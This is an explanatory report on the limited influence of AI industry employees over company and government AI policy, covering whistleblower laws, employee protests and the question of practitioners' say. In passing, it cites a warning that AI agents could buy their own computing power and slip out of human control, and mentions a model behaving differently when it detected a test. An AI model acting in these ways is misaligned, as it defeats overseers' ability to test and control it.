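For *Levers of Power in the Field of AI*, Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues (2025) sent tailored questionnaires to 12 decision-makers in government, business, universities and civil society. Most felt able to make significant changes in their own institution, even in a national senate or a large religious congregation, but few dealt regularly with interest groups outside that institution.

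If that pattern is common, many people with authority over how AI is used have little contact with the organisations that could take their concerns to a legislature. A university dean, for example, could decide how her staff use AI without knowing which official was drafting the rules for its developers. The senator in the study was an exception. He relied on interest groups to explain issues, asked who disagreed with them, and told them he would discount their views if they hid a major objection.

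Twelve people are too few to establish how common the pattern is. Even if they were a random sample and nine of them felt powerful, the true share among all decision-makers could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 95%. The sample was not random, because Mackenzie and colleagues chose people who already had considerable power over their institutions' strategy. All of them worked in North America or Europe. One was a rabbi with no concerns about AI in his work, so the sample extends well beyond people who build or regulate advanced AI.

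The answers also reflect how powerful people feel, which may differ from what they can do. Almost all said stakeholders could contact them, but Mackenzie and colleagues think the general public can't in practice reach most of them. One public servant in AI policy said the public could reach them, yet declined to answer most questions for political and security reasons. Some individual accounts also fit the general finding poorly. A policymaker at an AI research institute reported minimal influence there, and the senator reported little influence over the people he worked with. The study usefully suggests that power inside an institution and links to outside groups may not go together, but Mackenzie and colleagues call the study preliminary.

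### Ethics staff who don't control the product

Many technology companies employ people to worry about AI's effects but give them little authority. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at technology companies. These staff relied on informal relationships and the support of senior managers because product teams had the final say over their products. They also struggled to explain harms that had not happened yet.

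Practitioners succeeded most often when they could argue that a change was needed to comply with a regulation or would improve the product. A biased hiring tool, for instance, may break the law and annoy customers, so a product team has two reasons to fix it. A concern that the tool will gradually make employers less accountable may be just as serious, but it fits neither argument. Ahlawat and colleagues conclude that companies end up with a narrow version of ethics.

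Vague rules leave practitioners with more discretion than they may want. *Understanding Industry Practitioners' Experiences in Generative AI Governance* (Do, Babbar and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with ten people who develop, test or monitor AI systems. One said she used "my own moral compass" when a model's answer fell into a grey area. Another had to decide how much governance their firm's model needed because the policy on discriminatory effects was unclear. Both had some power over individual decisions but could not clarify the rules.

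National policy can constrain companies and also give their staff more influence. When a government requires a risk assessment, the person responsible for it no longer has to persuade a product manager that risks deserve attention. Some staff support regulation partly for this reason, but they can't get a law passed through their jobs.

### What whistleblowers may report

An employee whose managers ignore a concern can take it to the authorities, but American employers can generally dismiss staff without giving a reason. Whistleblower laws make exceptions. California's SB 53 protects some AI staff, and a bill in Congress would protect many more. The EU applies its general whistleblower directive to breaches of the AI Act.

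| | SB 53 (California) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | EU directive and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Introduced in Congress in May 2025 | Covers AI Act breaches since August 2026 |
| Who has protection | Employees of frontier developers whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and contractors who work on AI, including former ones | Employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff |
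| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of federal law, a substantial and specific danger that the company has not properly addressed, or weak security that could let foreigners take the technology | A breach of the AI Act or certain other EU laws |
| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues able to act | Federal authorities, Congress or managers | The company or the authorities; the public in limited circumstances |
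| Main omissions | Contractors, most other staff, and disclosures to the press | Disclosures to the press | Dangers that break no EU law |

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must let covered staff report anonymously inside the company and update them monthly on any investigation. If a company punishes someone for a report, it must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

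Suppose an engineer who trains models learns that her company is about to release one without testing whether it helps people make biological weapons. If assessing risk isn't part of her job, SB 53's whistleblower clause does not cover her. An older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the government. That law would help her if the company had promised the test in its published safety framework, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks. If the company had made no such promise, she might have no violation to report. The federal bill would fill that gap by protecting reports of serious danger as well as breaches of law, but it will expire in January if Congress has not passed it.

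The EU directive is the only one of the three that protects some people who go public, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. It may do little for the staff of most frontier developers, who work in the United States. A researcher in San Francisco can report to the AI Office in Brussels, but she would have trouble using European law to get her job back.

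None of these laws helps someone whose complaint is about national policy. An employee who believes Congress should license frontier models has no wrongdoing to disclose. Whistleblowing can affect policy by giving officials new facts, but they still decide what to do with those facts.

### From Project Maven to the "right to warn"

Employees have had more success changing a company's policy by acting together. In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone footage under Project Maven. Several thousand employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. A smaller group of engineers refused to build a security feature that Google needed for sensitive government work, and managers postponed the feature.

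This was a clear victory over Google but had little effect on the Pentagon, which continued Maven with other contractors. It did not last at Google either, as the company removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance in February 2025. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, described machine-learning researchers as an influential group partly because some had acted against uses they considered unethical. Maven supports that view when the influence is over a single employer's decisions, at least while the employees remain organised.

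OpenAI's staff showed even greater power over their company in November 2023. After the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. He was back within five days. Microsoft had offered them jobs, so they had little to lose by leaving. Staff who want their company to slow down rarely have a similar offer or such wide agreement among their colleagues.

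The "right to warn" letter of June 2024, signed by 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, asked for protection for employees who criticise their companies. It asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, support open criticism, and not punish people who go public after other channels fail.

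The letter came weeks after the news site Vox revealed that departing OpenAI employees could lose equity they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI released former staff from these agreements before the letter appeared, so press coverage deserves more of the credit. The letter did not produce an industry-wide commitment. California later granted part of what it asked for through SB 53, but without the protection for going public. Another California bill, SB 1047, had proposed protecting AI whistleblowers before the letter, so the signatories probably added support to an existing idea.

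### Staff in the Pentagon dispute

When the Pentagon demanded in February 2026 that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" of its model, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their own companies to join Anthropic in refusing to let the military use their models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing people without human oversight.

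OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's ban on Anthropic. It said the agreement respected similar limits, and a few days later it added wording against domestic surveillance. Both employees and many customers had criticised the deal, so the change can't be credited to staff alone. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in protest in March.

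More than 30 OpenAI and Google employees, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit in California. Such a brief lets outsiders offer a judge technical knowledge without having been injured themselves, and these signatories were especially credible because they worked for Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic won that case, though it also had much other support and strong arguments of its own. It then lost in the Washington appeals court.

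The staff therefore had some influence on one company's contract and possibly a little on one court, but they did not change the government's policy that AI suppliers must allow any lawful use.

### A thousand employees ask for a way to slow down

In July 2026 staff of the leading companies addressed the US government directly in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatories. The statement asks the government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories fear that AI systems will soon do AI research themselves and improve faster than people can understand or control. Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatories by 29 July.

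Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement is therefore hard to use as a test of what employees can achieve, because some of the signatories run the companies and can speak to the president. Their signatures also show that even those executives don't think they can solve the problem alone. The statement says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down by itself.

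The administration was unreceptive. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a Treasury official as saying "We can't pause", because China won't. It also cites an essay by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who was by then OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warning that people could lose control of AI agents that earn money and buy their own computing power. The accord that Trump signed with six companies later that month promised no tools for slowing development.

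Resignations have drawn attention to the same fear. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, saying that neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was "acting responsibly". Common Dreams reports that he accused both of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. An employee who resigns can speak more freely and may reach legislators through the press, but loses any say in what the company does next, and the company can hire a less worried replacement.

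### Why the gap persists

The largest cause of the gap is that a company's policy binds only that company. If staff persuade one of five similar developers to delay a dangerous model by six months, the public still faces the same risks from the other four. The company also loses customers, which gives its managers a reason to refuse next time. A law that applied to all five would remove that disadvantage, but employees cannot enact one.

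Staff at one company have real leverage over that company, but only coordination could turn it into leverage over the industry. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a 2026 forum post, identifies this problem correctly and suggests how staff might get round it. Researchers at the leading developers would pledge to walk out together once enough others had made the same pledge, so nobody would have to go first. The proposed list of companies includes Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, and the post raises the question of whether Chinese researchers would be less willing or able to take part. The plan remains a proposal, and it would also depend on people keeping their promise on the day, when those who stayed could expect large pay rises.

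Secrecy makes such coordination harder and weakens employees' arguments to officials. Someone who has signed a confidentiality agreement may be free to tell a senator that testing is inadequate but not to describe the test. The senator then hears a general warning from an unfamiliar engineer and a detailed reassurance from the company's lobbyists. Companies have legitimate secrets, since publishing how a model helps attackers could help more of them. Whistleblower laws handle this conflict between secrecy and informing officials fairly well by letting staff take details to the authorities, but they protect too few people and topics to support ordinary policy advice.

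Employees who protest or speak out can lose their jobs, though the risk varies widely. Google dismissed about 50 employees in 2024 after sit-ins against a contract with the Israeli government. A famous researcher with several job offers can speak bluntly at less risk. Neel Nanda said in September 2026, while working at Google DeepMind, that AI had at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. A junior contractor on a work visa would risk much more by saying the same thing, and a reporter would be less likely to quote her.

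Lack of time and policy skill probably contributes to the gap too, though the evidence is mostly indirect. An engineer who wants to influence an export rule has to know that the rule exists, which office is drafting it and what that office can legally change. Companies pay people to keep track of this all year. Most people who commented to the US government on open model weights answered only a few of its questions. Training would help more with this cause of the gap than with the others, as would organisations that turn a researcher's knowledge into a usable amendment.

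Even with time and protection, practitioners would not all ask for the same thing. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 51% thought artificial general intelligence (usually defined as AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks) was inevitable, and 24% did not. Those who thought it was inevitable were more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. A majority wanted advanced models to be open source, which many people concerned about misuse oppose. Researchers in companies were more likely than others to think the public worries too much. *Pacing the Frontier* could attract over a thousand names partly because it asks for tools to slow development without saying when anyone should use them. A bill would have to say when, and would probably lose the support of some signatories.

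### Should practitioners have more say than other citizens?

The gap is a problem only if practitioners ought to have more influence than they do. The political scientist Robert Dahl gave a strong reason to doubt this in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). He argued that decisions about nuclear strategy require moral judgement as well as technical knowledge, and that specialists have no special competence in moral judgement. The same is true of decisions about advanced AI. An engineer may be able to estimate how likely a model is to help a terrorist, but her training doesn't make her an expert on how much risk the public should accept in return for better medicines.

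Practitioners also differ from the people who would live under their preferred rules. Of the researchers who responded to O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 81% were men and 93% had a graduate degree. They were a third as likely as the British public to think AI's risks outweigh its benefits. Many people in the industry own shares in AI companies, so they would lose money under strict regulation, while most voters would not. If legislators followed AI researchers' average opinion, policy could be more favourable to AI than the public wants.

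O'Donovan and colleagues add that the people closest to a technology tend to be more uncertain about it than those slightly further away. They prefer a wider public conversation to treating researchers as forecasters. That is a good argument against letting a few famous scientists speak for the field, but also a reason to hear from more practitioners, since it is useful for legislators to know how uncertain those closest to the work are.

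Dahl's argument is about who decides, so practitioners can still supply facts that only they have. A safety tester may know, for example, that a model behaved differently when it detected a test, which no voter could find out independently. Letting her tell a regulator gives her no extra vote on what the law should be. It also reduces an existing inequality, because her company's executives already describe the same model to presidents and senators, and officials can't check their account without someone else who has seen the results.
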